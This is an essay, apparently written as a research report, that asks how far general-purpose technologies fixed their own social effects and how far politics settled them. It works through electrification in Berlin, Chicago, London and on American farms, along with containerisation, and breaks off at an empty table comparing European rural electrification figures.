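# What decided the social effects of electricity, mass production, the shipping container and the internet, and what this suggests for AI

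## How to tell what a technology fixed from what politics settled

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and the internet. Such technologies change wages, prices, the layout of cities and the balance of power between firms and governments. Some of these changes follow from the machinery and occur wherever people install it, while others depend on who owns the machinery, who pays for it and whether anyone compensates the people who lose by it. Technological determinists attribute most of the changes to the machinery, and their critics attribute most of them to social choice, but one can also examine each case separately by comparing places that adopted the same equipment under different political arrangements.

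Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this question a practical one. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, describes AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, and concludes from electricity and the digital computer that such technologies bring broad economic, military and political change, though slowly and in a staggered way. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also thinks AI probably belongs in this class, and expects its economic effects to depend on organisation, distribution and policy. People who want those effects to be good can work on technical alignment, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. They can also do institutional work, which means trying to shape the laws, agencies, contracts, ownership rules and norms that govern how people build and use AI. If the technology itself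 determines most of its social effects, institutional work can do little more than soften them. But an AI system that does exactly what its owner intends may still leave many people worse off if politics settles most of those effects.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The term comes from a 1995 paper on "engines of growth" by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) restates the three parts of their definition as general applicability, technological dynamism and innovational complementarities. A technology is generally applicable if a wide range of industries use it as an input. It is dynamic if its performance or efficiency improves quickly, driven by those industries' growing spending. It has innovational complementarities if it gives those industries more reason to invent, and their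 inventions then make it worth improving the technology further. This loop can also run backwards. Producers who expect few customers invest little, and customers stay away from a poor product.

Electricity and the internet plainly qualify, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of a regular survey of American science, lists both. Mass production is more a way of organising work than a device, but it still counts as technology under the definition Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey use in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They define technology as knowledge of how to create economic value, including how machines are arranged on a factory floor. They also point out that these cases are closely linked. Electric motors on each machine replaced the central drive shaft of the steam-powered factory, so managers could place machines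 in the order of production, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Electricity later enabled the computer, and the computer enabled the internet.

The shipping container is harder to classify because it does only one thing. Bekar and colleagues offer a narrow definition of a general-purpose technology, which requires many uses across the economy, and a broader one, which requires only wide use and so includes the railway, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. The container fails the narrow definition but has a fair claim under the broad one, since it called for new cranes, ships, ports and storage. But Bekar and colleagues also say that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, and exporters could still send goods loose in a ship's hold. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject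 that condition. They observe that nobody doubts electricity is a general-purpose technology, even though gas companies competed hard with it for the household market in the 1930s.

Some historians doubt that the category is useful. Alexander Field, whose objections Bekar and colleagues answer at length, notes that the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably enormous effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effects. The label matters little for comparing regimes, but it does matter that Bekar and colleagues define the class by technical characteristics and not by large economic effects. Lasers, for example, meet all their criteria but caused no great upheaval, because they fitted into the existing economy. If the definition included upheaval, nobody could ask whether the technology causes it.

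Vannuccini and Prytkova thought in 2021 that it was premature to call AI a general-purpose technology, and that it looked more like a large technical system, an infrastructure with many interlocking parts. The first claim is now out of date. The second may well be right, but it distinguishes AI from the older cases less than it seems to, since electricity was also a system of generators, transformers and transmission lines.

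The container offers an unusually clean test because so many countries adopted nearly identical equipment within a short time. In the early years American shipping lines used boxes of incompatible sizes, most often 35 feet long according to *The Dawn of Containerization*. An international standard, which accounts date variously between 1965 and 1968, then made 20-foot and 40-foot boxes the norm. After that, containers spread very fast. Rua (2014), in *Diffusion of Containerization*, found that they reached half of all countries in 20 years, compared with 35 years for trucks and 79 for freight railways. India, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines all had container ports before 1971, at about the same time as most of Western Europe. These countries had little in common politically, but they were handling the same box. Electricity is a less clean test because the equipment varied. Britain alone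 once had 17 different supply frequencies, so comparing two electrified cities partly means comparing different machines.

### Same machinery, different politics

Politics can change whether and when a country adopts a technology, which form the technology takes, and who gains or loses from it. Adoption can depend on legislation. The promoters of the Stockton and Darlington Railway, which opened in 1825, needed an act of Parliament to buy land compulsorily, since landowners along the route could otherwise have demanded heavy charges for passage. Politics also affected the form of Britain's electricity supply. Frequencies differed because municipal and private suppliers built to their own specifications, and local pride helped keep their systems separate. As for gains and losses, dockworkers at two ports with the same cranes could fare differently if the law at one port obliged employers to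 keep them on the payroll and the law at the other let employers dismiss them.

These are easy to confuse. Evidence that a government could have delayed a technology by ten years does not show that it could have changed who profited in the end. A government may also have had very little choice about whether to adopt a technology but a good deal of choice about how the gains and losses were distributed. This was probably true of containers in many countries. Rua found that, apart from the pioneers, most countries built their first container port only after more than 60 percent of their trading partners, weighted by trade, had done so. A country in that position could stay out only at a considerable cost to its exporters, but this pressure did not determine how it treated its dockworkers.

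The test is whether an effect changes when the regime does, a regime being the laws, owners and bargains under which people use the machinery. An effect that appears under every regime points to a technical feature, meaning a property of the machinery or design that holds wherever it is used, such as unit costs that fall with scale. If the effect differs between regimes using the same machinery, it points to a political settlement, which is a lasting arrangement, by law, regulation, ownership or bargaining, over who controls a technology, who pays and who gains. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2020) stresses that container ports need much more land than the docks they replaced, and it is hard to see how a labour law or a change of owner could alter that. The treatment of the people who worked on the old docks, however, could vary with the regime.

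A finding that politics settled an effect is more secure than a finding that technology fixed it. A difference between two well-matched regimes shows that the machinery allows at least two outcomes. An effect found in every regime tried so far might still be absent under one nobody has tried. If all governments had happened to let employers dismiss workers at will, mass dismissal would look like a technical feature of the crane, and a single country with a different law would be enough to overturn that conclusion.

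### Measuring the difference

Historians can often make such comparisons only by describing the cases. Where there are good figures, economists use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that received something with the change in places that did not. In an invented example, a port's traffic grows from 50 to 100 ships a month in the decade after it installs container cranes, while a similar port without cranes grows from 50 to 70. Since the port without cranes gained 20 ships a month, the other port would probably have gained 20 anyway. The estimated effect of the cranes is therefore 30 ships a month, rather than the 50 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

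The method assumes that the two ports would have grown alike if neither had bought cranes. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the ports were growing alike beforehand. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, applied the method to trade among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, treating a pair of countries as containerised once both had container facilities. They estimated that containerisation had increased trade between rich countries by about 1,240 percent after 15 years. Across the whole sample, however, trade between pairs that later adopted containers was already growing at a different rate from trade between other pairs. They then compared goods that fit into containers with goods that do not, among pairs of countries that had both adopted. For trade between rich countries, the difference in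 growth between the two kinds of goods was 17.4 percent, a figure they regard as more likely to be causal. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them still shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of comparison group.

Many technologies have no such group. Cave and colleagues say that studies of general-purpose technologies often lack a suitable base case, so researchers have to imagine one. For example, one estimate compares Britain in 1865 with an imagined Britain that had only coaches. It finds that passenger railways saved either 2.1 or 5.8 percent of national income, depending on how much value is placed on passengers' comfort.

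### Why there is no single percentage for politics

Even perfect data would not show what share of an effect politics caused. A port with 100 dock jobs illustrates why. The figures below are invented, and real ports had more complicated histories.

| Invented figures | Jobs without containers | Jobs with containers | Jobs lost to containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job guarantees | 100 | 30 | 70 |
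| Job guarantees | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Without containers, the port keeps its 100 workers whether or not they have guarantees. If containers arrive, it loses 70 jobs without guarantees and 30 with them, so the guarantees save 40 jobs.

There is no single correct way to divide the loss of 70 jobs in the unprotected port between technology and politics, because the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. One could attribute all 70 to containers, since without them nobody would have lost a job. One could also attribute 30 to containers, which would have removed that many jobs even with guarantees, and the other 40 to the missing guarantees, which makes politics responsible for more than half. Both answers use the same four numbers correctly. Averaging them assigns 50 jobs to containers and 20 to the missing guarantees, but this is only an accounting convention. A conditional statement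 is defensible, for example that once containers had come, guarantees preserved 40 jobs.

The example also shows that the test can give a mixed result. Jobs fall under both regimes, which suggests that the machinery causes some loss, but they fall by different amounts, which suggests that bargaining can change the size of the loss. Even the smaller loss may not have been inevitable, since a stricter guarantee might have kept all 100 people on the payroll with less to do. In that case, the technology would determine only the fall in hours of labour per ton of cargo, and the number of jobs would depend entirely on the political settlement.

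### Where the comparison can mislead

Political regimes also differ in wealth and geography, and either may produce an effect that looks political. In Rua's data, countries with higher incomes and more trade with the United States were more likely to adopt containers, so early and late adopters had different kinds of economy from the start. Within countries, Ducruet and colleagues found that container ports tended to go to cities where land was cheap, because the ports take up so much of it. Anyone comparing labour relations in the new and old ports would therefore also be comparing cities where land was cheap with cities where it was expensive. Careful matching helps, but it is seldom possible to match on everything.

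The test is also harder to apply because politics may respond to the technology. A great deal of trade had to pass through the railways, and according to Cave and colleagues, this bottleneck led to a powerful collusive trust, which in turn led to the first effective antitrust laws. Those laws were a political settlement, but without the railways legislators might not have written them when they did. If every country with railways had passed similar laws, antitrust would have counted as a technical feature under the test, which is at best half true. Politics can also affect when a technology is adopted. According to Bernhofen and colleagues, union resistance on the docks and a lack of specialised cranes held back container shipping until the mid-1950s. Where unions or governments can delay a technology, the places that adopt it early are not a fair sample of political conditions.

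Finally, differences between regimes may fade over decades, so the answer can depend on the year one looks. Britain's 17 electrical frequencies eventually became one. This convergence was partly political, because a public board set up by the government in the 1920s pushed it through despite local pride and the cost of converting generators. A determinist could still fairly take it as a sign that the economics of large networks decided the outcome in the end. Other effects appear only with time. Kishtainy, drawing on the work of the economic historian Robert Allen, recounts that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated. An observer in 1840 would have had good reason to think that mechanisation did nothing for wages, which began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

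## Electricity in Berlin, Chicago and London, 1880s to 1920s

The electricity systems of Berlin, Chicago and London grew apart for about forty years and then became more alike. Companies in all three cities began selling electric light in the 1880s and could buy much the same equipment. By 1914 Berlin and Chicago each relied on a few large power stations, while London had dozens of small ones. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian of technology Thomas Hughes compared the three cities. He called his chapter on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology" and the one on London "The Primacy of Politics", and he thought that Berlin had coordinated technology and politics.

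### The engineering all three cities shared

Cheap electricity for a whole city depended on improvements made after 1880. History Today's *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry* says that inventors had made all the discoveries an electricity industry needed by that year, which is fair for lighting. Generators later became much larger, and a large one cost less per unit of output than several small ones. The steam turbine, which replaced the piston engine in power stations from about 1900, widened this advantage. A single turbine produced so much power that its owner had to find customers over a larger area.

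Alternating current made the larger area possible. The power a wire carries equals voltage times current, while the heat it wastes rises with the square of the current. If a utility raises the voltage tenfold, it can send the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. As Wonders of World Engineering explained, alternating current is easy to convert to a high voltage for transmission, and a transformer near the customer can lower it again. Engineers had no equally simple way to change the voltage of direct current, so an early direct-current station could serve customers only within a mile or so.

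The remaining problem was keeping the machines busy. Utilities could not store electricity economically, so they needed enough plant to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, and they paid interest on it even when it stood idle. Engineers measured how steadily the plant was used with the load factor, which Phenomenal World's *Democratic Decarbonization?* (2025) defines as the ratio of average to maximum demand over a given period.

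Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1,000-kilowatt station serves only lighting customers, who use its full output for four hours each evening and none otherwise. It sells 4,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and its load factor is 17 percent. Interest and other fixed costs, which exclude fuel, come to $120 a day, or three cents per kilowatt-hour. A factory then signs up to use 1,000 kilowatts for eight daylight hours. Sales triple to 12,000 kilowatt-hours a day, the load factor rises to 50 percent, and the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to one cent, without the company buying any new machines.

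Real customers' demand overlapped more than in this example. On a dark December afternoon, factories, trams and lamps all drew power at once. But a utility with many kinds of customer could keep its generators busy for more of the day than one that sold only light, and a larger territory was more likely to include that mix. Large stations and wide networks therefore had an engineering advantage in every city.

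### Few large stations or many small ones

In Chicago this was largely the work of Samuel Insull, an English immigrant who had been Thomas Edison's secretary. Hughes describes his methods in *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of the later book *American Genesis*. Insull took over a small utility in 1892 and within three decades had absorbed about twenty others to form Commonwealth Edison, a monopoly in the city. He cut prices to increase sales, and offered lower rates to customers who would use power when demand was low, such as chemical plants that ran through the night. In 1909 he opened an Electric Shop, with domestic appliances on the ground floor and industrial motors below.

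Berlin also concentrated its supply, but through an agreement between a private utility and the city. In *What's Old Is New Again*, Sourgens summarises Hughes's account of the agreement as a bargain between investors, industry and elected leaders, in which the city supported the business and the business extended its services. Sourgens considers it one of the most successful public-private partnerships in the history of electrification. But the bargain was fragile, and it broke when the First World War diverted coal to the arms industry. The city bought the utility out.

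In Greater London on the eve of the war, Hughes counted 65 electricity utilities and 70 generating stations, with an average capacity of only about 5,300 kilowatts. A single turbine that Insull installed in 1903 produced almost as much. Burne, in *The Electric Power Stations of London*, surveyed some forty of the city's stations a few years before the war and found nearly 1,000 boilers and over 500 engines and dynamos. The 65 utilities used 10 different frequencies, 32 voltages for transmission and 24 for distribution. Neighbouring utilities with different frequencies could not easily share spare capacity, and a family that moved a few streets might find that its lamps no longer worked.

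### How Parliament and the local authorities divided London

Companies had to dig up the streets to lay mains, and local authorities controlled the streets. Parliament had also seen gas companies exploit their monopolies, and it expected local authorities to supply electricity themselves eventually. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 therefore allowed private companies to supply a district, with official permission, if the local authority did not. After 21 years the authority could buy the company for the second-hand value of its equipment and pay nothing for the business it had built up. Gordon's *The State and Electrical Distribution*, a Victorian essay hostile to state control, described the bill as the first attempt to regulate the industry by a general act.

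Two years later nobody was supplying electricity under the Act. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and a wave of new companies followed. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) think many historians exaggerate when they blame the 1882 Act for Britain's slow start. Determined companies got round the Act. One in Liverpool strung its cables over the roofs instead of under the streets. Local authorities had bought 17 companies by 1914, and Kennedy and Delargy calculate that the sound ones had earned their investors an average of 11.1 percent a year. They conclude that the fear of compulsory purchase was misguided.

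This last argument is weaker than it looks. All 17 purchases took place after Parliament had softened the law, and at least 12 of the companies did not exist before then, so their profits are weak evidence of what an investor could reasonably expect in 1883.

Kennedy and Delargy's other explanation is stronger. In 1882 British electrical companies raised £2.2 million from the public, while Edison raised only about £370,000 in total before 1886. Almost half of the British money went to one manufacturer, Anglo-American Brush, and the firms that had bought rights to its equipment. Brush's directors paid out the cash as a special dividend and as bonuses to themselves, the shares collapsed, and British electrical engineers struggled to raise money for years afterwards. Someone comparing three cities can easily miss a financial scandal like this, which is neither a feature of the technology nor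 a lasting political settlement.

The scandal explains London's late start better than it explains why the city had 65 utilities. Local government matters more to the number of utilities, and Kennedy and Delargy largely agree with Hughes on this. They regard the presumption of municipal control as the fundamental obstacle, because it confined networks within municipal boundaries and so kept them from gaining the economies of alternating current. In 1889 a government committee restricted the plans of Sebastian de Ferranti, an engineer who wanted to supply a wide area of London with alternating current. In 1905 private promoters proposed large stations that would sell power in bulk to London's existing suppliers, but the London County Council fought the scheme and it failed.

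The Newcastle area was the only British region to escape municipal control and build a wide network, although it had the same national laws as London. According to Kennedy and Delargy, close family ties joined its leading engineers to powerful municipal and industrial interests, all of which wanted cheap power for many uses. Parliament had therefore made large systems difficult but not impossible to build, and the outcome also depended on whether local interests could agree.

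### Who got cheap power

Utilities in the three cities also sold electricity to different customers. In *The System Must Be First*, Hughes writes that London's utilities sold luxury light at a high profit to hotels, public buildings and wealthy households. Berlin's utility concentrated on large industrial firms and transport, and took little interest in poorer homes. In Chicago, Insull sold to a mass market, and he liked to show charts comparing London's high prices, wide margins and low output with Chicago's low prices, narrow margins and high output.

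Hughes attributes Insull's policy partly to a democratic spirit, but the load factor also gave Insull a commercial reason for it. Phenomenal World explains that American utilities typically charged industry the lowest rates, because factories could otherwise generate their own power and used it for much of the day. Household rates fell too, but not as far. Even in the late 1920s the average American household with electricity used only about 450 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for little more than lighting, according to *Killing Complaints with Courtesy* (2024), a study of relations between utilities and their customers. "Cheap power for the masses" in Chicago therefore meant affordable light, cheap tram rides and a few appliances.

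The effects on industry are harder to establish. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of the book, London's fragmented supply impeded its industrial development while Chicago's output rose rapidly. Expensive electricity plausibly discouraged London manufacturers from installing electric motors. But Chicago was also growing because of railways, immigration and its position in the grain and meat trades, and three cities are too few to separate these causes. Newcastle does not settle the question either, because its industries benefited from cheap electricity but also helped make it cheap.

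### Insull's bargain with the states

An American utility needed a franchise, a contract with the city that allowed it to operate there. Insull used his political influence in Chicago to enlarge his company's franchise, but it still stopped at the city limits. Franchises also left companies exposed to local politicians, and officials in numerous cities extorted money from their utilities. In 1898 Insull proposed to other utility managers that state governments should regulate them instead. The state would protect each company from competition in its territory and, in return, set its prices.

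Both sides could gain from this. A single network avoids duplicate wires in the same street, and a company without rivals can spread its fixed costs over all the customers in its area. Investors who expect a steady income also accept lower interest, which mattered a great deal because electricity was then the most capital-intensive part of the American economy. Customers would share in these savings if the state held prices down.

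Between 1907 and 1919, 36 states founded utility commissions. Historians disagree about why. Some think the companies captured the process, while others emphasise economies of scale or the Progressive movement's campaign against corruption. Insull's support shows that at least one powerful company wanted regulation, but reformers who distrusted him could want it too.

The commissions controlled prices imperfectly. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court had ruled that a regulated business had a constitutional right to a fair return on the fair value of its property. Most commissions took fair value to mean the cost of replacing the property, as estimated by appraisers whom the utilities paid. At an 8 percent return, a hypothetical plant that cost $1 million would earn $80,000 a year. If an appraiser put its replacement cost at $1.5 million, the company could charge customers enough to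 earn $120,000. According to Phenomenal World, rates generally fell in these decades because the technology was improving, but this practice kept them higher than they would otherwise have been. Customers whose bills were falling could not easily tell that they were paying too much.

State regulation also cannot explain Chicago's early lead. Commonwealth Edison was already famous as the world's leading utility in 1910, four years before Illinois's commission began work. Politically, its rise depended on the city franchise and Insull's skill at enlarging it. State regulation later protected the monopoly and let Insull extend his network across Illinois. It did not cover the holding companies, the parent firms through which he and others controlled utilities in many states. Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932, but the utilities they controlled survived, and juries acquitted him of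 fraud.

### The Central Electricity Board and London's convergence

Britain had some 600 separate power stations by the First World War, and wartime industry showed how badly they worked together. Committees studied the problem for years with little result. In 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board, a public corporation, to build a national grid of high-voltage lines. According to *The UK generation, transmission and distribution system*, the plan was to connect 126 of the largest and most efficient stations, close the others and standardise the frequency at 50 cycles a second. The Board directed the selected stations without taking them over, bought their output and sold it to local suppliers, who kept their customers. It drew first on the stations that generated most cheaply.

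Some private companies saw no need for this. *London Electricity Hub of Britain* (Bloomfield, 2024) describes the opposition of George Balfour, a member of Parliament who also chaired one of the largest electricity holding companies. Balfour argued that private firms could achieve similar ends. Philip Dawson, a consulting engineer and fellow member, supported the bill. Building the grid then required area plans, loans, equipment contracts, and public inquiries wherever communities objected to the transmission lines. The Minister of Transport made the final decision in those disputes.

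A determinist can make a good case from this history. Chicago had a private monopoly under state regulation, Berlin had a private utility and then a municipal one, and Britain had a public board above hundreds of local suppliers, yet all three came to rely on large, interconnected stations. Well before the First World War, Burne predicted in *Engineering Wonders of the World* that huge stations outside London, where land was cheap and coal and water were easy to obtain, would one day supply the city's small ones in bulk.

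But the three cases were not independent. The British government knew what Chicago had achieved, and in the 1920s it asked Insull to preside over the planning of the grid. Britain may have converged partly because it copied Chicago. Efficiency may not have been the only motive. *Security of Supply* (Coleman, 2019) interprets the grid as a defence policy, since a network with many routes could keep factories running through air raids, strikes or sabotage. Coleman notes that the plan dates from 1926, the year of the General Strike. A government committee had already recommended a grid in 1925, so the strike did not prompt it, though the fear of strikes may have.

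London's systems also converged slowly and incompletely. The Poverty Bay Herald's *London's Electricity* (1934) reported that six companies in central London had only just formed a committee to coordinate their distribution, and that a common voltage would require big mechanical changes. Hughes called this tendency of established systems to resist redirection "technological momentum". Even in 1947, when the government planned public boards to distribute electricity, it drew their detailed boundaries around the old suppliers' territories, according to *The South Eastern Electricity Board Area* (2024).

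The evidence therefore supports limited technological determinism. Alternating current and large turbines made small, isolated stations expensive everywhere, which put pressure on every government to allow larger networks. But London resisted for a generation, at considerable cost to its electricity customers, and gave way only after Parliament acted. The technology also did not determine who owned the grid, which belonged to a public board in Britain and to regulated private companies in Illinois.

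### Making electricity safe

Some dangers of electricity were the same under every government. Too much current overheats a thin wire, and a person who touches a bare high-voltage line may die. Engineers knew the basic remedies early, such as fuses, thicker wires, better insulation and underground cables. But these cost money, and the people who saved money by leaving them out were often not the ones who got hurt.

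Fire insurers were among the first to set rules for electrical installations, because they paid for the fires. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued its rules in 1881, and insurers charged lower premiums for buildings that followed them. In Britain, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians published its own fire rules in 1882. Rules appeared early and close together in both countries, which suggests that the hazard itself made some response necessary.

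Insurers had much less reason to worry about the wires over New York's streets, where lighting cables hung among telegraph and telephone lines. These wires killed several people in 1889, including John Feeks, a lineman who was electrocuted in front of a crowd in Manhattan that October. The deaths caused a public outcry, which Edison used against his competitors. His company sold low-voltage direct current, and he argued for banning alternating current. He also opposed burying the wires, saying this would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and offices.

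Edison was right that high voltages were dangerous, and his own system used low ones. But some street lamps ran on high-voltage direct current, so a ban on alternating current would have left their wires in place. Insulating and burying wires addressed the danger from both kinds of current. New York ordered dangerous wires taken down, but the companies delayed their removal with court injunctions. When the city enforced the order, so much of the network lost power that many New Yorkers relied on gaslight and candles on New Year's Eve 1889.

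Edison's campaign did not stop alternating current, because its advantage over long distances was too great. Sourgens stresses that the dispute ended more in a combination of the two systems than in a victory for one. Engineers developed an alternating-current system that could also feed the existing direct-current networks, so cities did not have to scrap networks they had already paid for.

Wiring rules became more uniform in the following decade. Engineers, insurers and other bodies agreed on a national electrical code in 1897. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation that grew out of the insurance industry, examined sockets, switches and wires, and published a list of approved fittings in 1898. Engineers could work out how much current a wire could safely carry, but a code could not by itself make a landlord replace bad wiring. That took an insurer who would charge more, or a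 state or city that wrote the code into law and sent inspectors.

### Beyond the three cities

Safety rules show how hard it is to say where engineering stops and politics begins, and some readers think Hughes separates the two too neatly. Spinuzzi (2004), in *Reading :: Networks of Power*, agrees with the sociologist Andrew Pickering that it was a mistake to describe technology as dominant in Chicago and politics as dominant in London, since each was part of the other in both places. Joerges (1999), in *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, finds that later scholars quote Hughes on how closely the two are interwoven but still treat them as separate systems. Joerges also finds the opposite fault in scholars who cite Hughes to support studies that hardly mention turbines and power lines.

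Hughes's own evidence supports the objection on Chicago. Insull needed political power to enlarge his franchise, and he wanted the state to protect his monopoly. Chicago had as much politics as London, but its politics suited large machines. Chicago therefore does not show how electricity develops without political influence. The comparison between the cities still holds, because it depends on the different results that similar equipment produced and not on the label attached to each city.

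Hofmänner (2020), in *Science & Technology Studies Elsewhere*, tests Hughes's model on a city outside Europe and North America: Johannesburg, which began as a gold-mining camp in 1886. By the eve of the First World War, British and German owners had built one of the largest power schemes in the world there, within a few years, to supply the mines. This network developed outside municipal control, whereas Berlin's and Chicago's had grown step by step through negotiation with local governments. Municipal uses took barely 1 percent of Johannesburg's output in 1914.

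Johannesburg had large power stations like Chicago's but hardly any of the same public benefits. Large stations lower the cost of power, but their owners may choose to sell nearly all of it to one industry. Hofmänner also claims, more boldly, that electrification in Berlin, Chicago and London might have gone differently without Johannesburg. If that is right, the cities Hughes compares were less self-contained than he assumes, and some apparent effects of local politics may have had causes abroad.

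Electrification was uncertain in the United States too. *Networks of Power* follows successful utilities, but *Killing Complaints with Courtesy* describes many others that went bankrupt or nearly did before 1930. Gas companies competed for the same customers, and customers distrusted their meters and complained about their bills. One industry leader thought that utilities lost money on any household using less than 400 kilowatt-hours a year, and the average home in the late 1920s used barely more than that. Utilities spent heavily on salesmen, repairs and polite meter readers to persuade people to use more.

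The same study contrasts this with cities in sub-Saharan Africa, many of which have had central power stations for more than a century. Power cuts are frequent there, and households and businesses with a grid connection still rely heavily on charcoal, wood, kerosene and diesel.

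## Electricity on farms, 1920s to 1960, and later trials

Most American farm families in the 1920s had no power line within reach. Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, report that 85 percent of non-farm homes had electricity in 1930, up from 5 percent in 1900, but fewer than 10 percent of farms did. By 1960 nearly every farm had it. Towns and farms used the same kinds of generator, wire and lamp, so the technology alone does not explain the thirty-year delay. The delay came partly from the cost of reaching scattered farms and partly from decisions that utilities and governments could have made differently.

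### Three customers to a mile

A General Electric magazine explained in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city, but only three on average in the country. If a mile cost $2,000, a utility had to recover $20 from each of 100 city customers, but $667 from each of three farms. Companies therefore usually asked farmers to pay for the line themselves, at $2,000 to $3,000 a mile according to *Rural Lines—USA* (1972), an official history by the Rural Electrification Administration.

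The industry's own tests gave mixed results. The National Electric Light Association, the utilities' trade body, supervised the building of lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. In 1923 it also organised a committee of farm groups, government agencies and equipment makers, which ran a six-mile line to 20 farms near Red Wing, Minnesota. The committee equipped about half the farmhouses with almost every electrical appliance then invented, and put motors and lights in the barns. It set rates that would cover its costs with three customers per mile of line.

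Lewis and Severnini went back to the project's monthly records, which run to 1928. The farms used 50 percent more electricity than forecast, and 70 percent of it went to lighting, household appliances and pumping water. Their total use was also fairly steady over the year, which made them easier to supply than a customer who needed power only at harvest. But the participants used the equipment for free, so Red Wing showed how much electricity a fully equipped farm would use without showing how many farmers could afford the equipment.

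The cost of a line was also disputed. Morris Cooke, an engineer who advised New York's state power authority, added up the labour and materials and concluded in 1933 that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed. In *Electrifying the Countryside*, Cooke (1935) also accused the companies of connecting the more prosperous farms and leaving the poorer ones between the lines even more isolated. By then he was running the government's alternative to the companies, so he was not neutral.

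Historian Richard Hirsh thinks the usual story is unfair to the utilities. In *Powering American Farms*, he shows that they quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933, and that enthusiasts inside the industry developed much of the knowledge the government later relied on. If that growth had continued, half of all farms would have had power by the mid-1940s. But the companies had started from a very small number and connected the easiest farms first. In the first half of the 1930s, the share of farms with power barely rose. Vaheesan's *Democratic Abundance* cites Cooke's 1936 estimate that the private sector would need another 50 years to reach half of all farms.

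### How the Rural Electrification Administration worked

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 as part of an unemployment relief programme. Cooke, its first head, insisted that it lend money rather than give it away, and he expected the utilities to borrow. Few applied, and those that did proposed rates he thought far too high. An industry committee reported that "very few farms requiring electricity for major farm purposes" still lacked it, although 89 percent of farms then had no service. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 gave preference to public bodies and non-profit organisations, and about 90 percent of the money went to customer-owned cooperatives.

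A cooperative usually began when a few farmers called a meeting and signed up their neighbours at $5 each. If they could find about three members for every mile of line, the REA was likely to lend. They also had to incorporate, but most states had no law that clearly allowed electric cooperatives, so the REA's lawyers drafted a model law, which 23 states had passed by 1940. It exempted cooperatives from state utility commissions, on the argument that customers who own their supplier can regulate it themselves. Some private companies sent people to the early meetings to frighten farmers about what they would owe if the cooperative failed, although a member risked only the $5.

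The cooperative then had to find cheap power. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) explain in *Flip the Switch* that wholesale electricity made up about three-quarters of a borrower's payments, so the REA rejected applicants who could not buy it cheaply enough. It looked for a rate of about one cent a kilowatt-hour, and in a few cases it lent money for a generating plant instead. Members were expected to let the lines cross their land without payment, and a farmer who lived too far from the route had to pay extra. When a cooperative in Georgia asked one man for $165 to extend its line to his house, he spent $50 on moving the house to the line instead.

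The loans ran for 25 years at close to 3 percent, roughly what the government paid to borrow, while private lenders would have charged 5 or 6 percent. A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line and served about 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms, or only about three customers per mile. Repayments came to $1,091 a month, or $1.36 per customer. At 5 percent interest, each customer's share would have been $1.68, or about $3.65 if the lines had also cost $2,000 a mile, a common price before the REA.

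By this calculation, cheap construction saved customers more than cheap credit did. REA engineers standardised the equipment and used stronger wire, which needed about 18 poles a mile instead of 30. Crews moved along the road, each doing one job. The cost fell to about $850 a mile. Rural lines were expensive per customer under any owner because customers were far apart, but how expensive they were depended partly on whether anyone had a reason to design a cheaper line.

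A power line was of little use to a family that could not afford to wire the house, so the REA made five-year loans for wiring. The 1936 Act also allowed loans for appliances and plumbing. Two other federal agencies, the Electric Home and Farm Authority and the Federal Housing Administration, had been expanding credit for the same purposes since 1934. According to Technology's Stories' *Meet Mr. Kilowatt*, the REA encouraged appliances, arguing that farmers could afford electricity only if they used it in as many ways as possible. Its reasoning resembled Insull's in Chicago, since a line cost the same however much current it carried.

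Two other measures changed the industry that sold the cooperatives their power. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and transmission lines and supplied cheap electricity across its region. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up many of the parent firms that had escaped the states' regulation of local monopolies. Vaheesan argues that private utilities also improved because they feared public competition, including municipal takeover, a threat Roosevelt called the "birch rod in the cupboard". He acknowledges that the federal dams displaced many people who were already poor or marginal and badly harmed the Columbia River salmon on which Native Americans depended.

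### Did 90 percent of French and German farms have power?

Accounts of the REA often say that Europe was far ahead. RE Magazine, published by the American electric cooperatives, reports that 10.9 percent of American farms had central-station power in 1935, compared with 90 percent in Germany and between 90 and 95 percent in France. It gives no source for the European figures. RFD-TV, a rural television network, gives almost the same French figure for "rural French" families, not all of whom farmed.

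The French figure of 90 to 95 percent for 1935 is most likely the share of communes, the country's smallest units of local government, that had electricity. This is consistent with Massé (2005), *Histoire de l'électrification rurale en France*, which reports 80 percent of communes in 1932 and 96 percent in 1937. But a commune with a connection usually contained people without one, as Coutard (2001) notes in *Imaginaire et réseaux techniques*. The share of the population with electricity in 1937 was lower, at nearly 90 percent, even with cities included.

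| Country and year | Share with electricity | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
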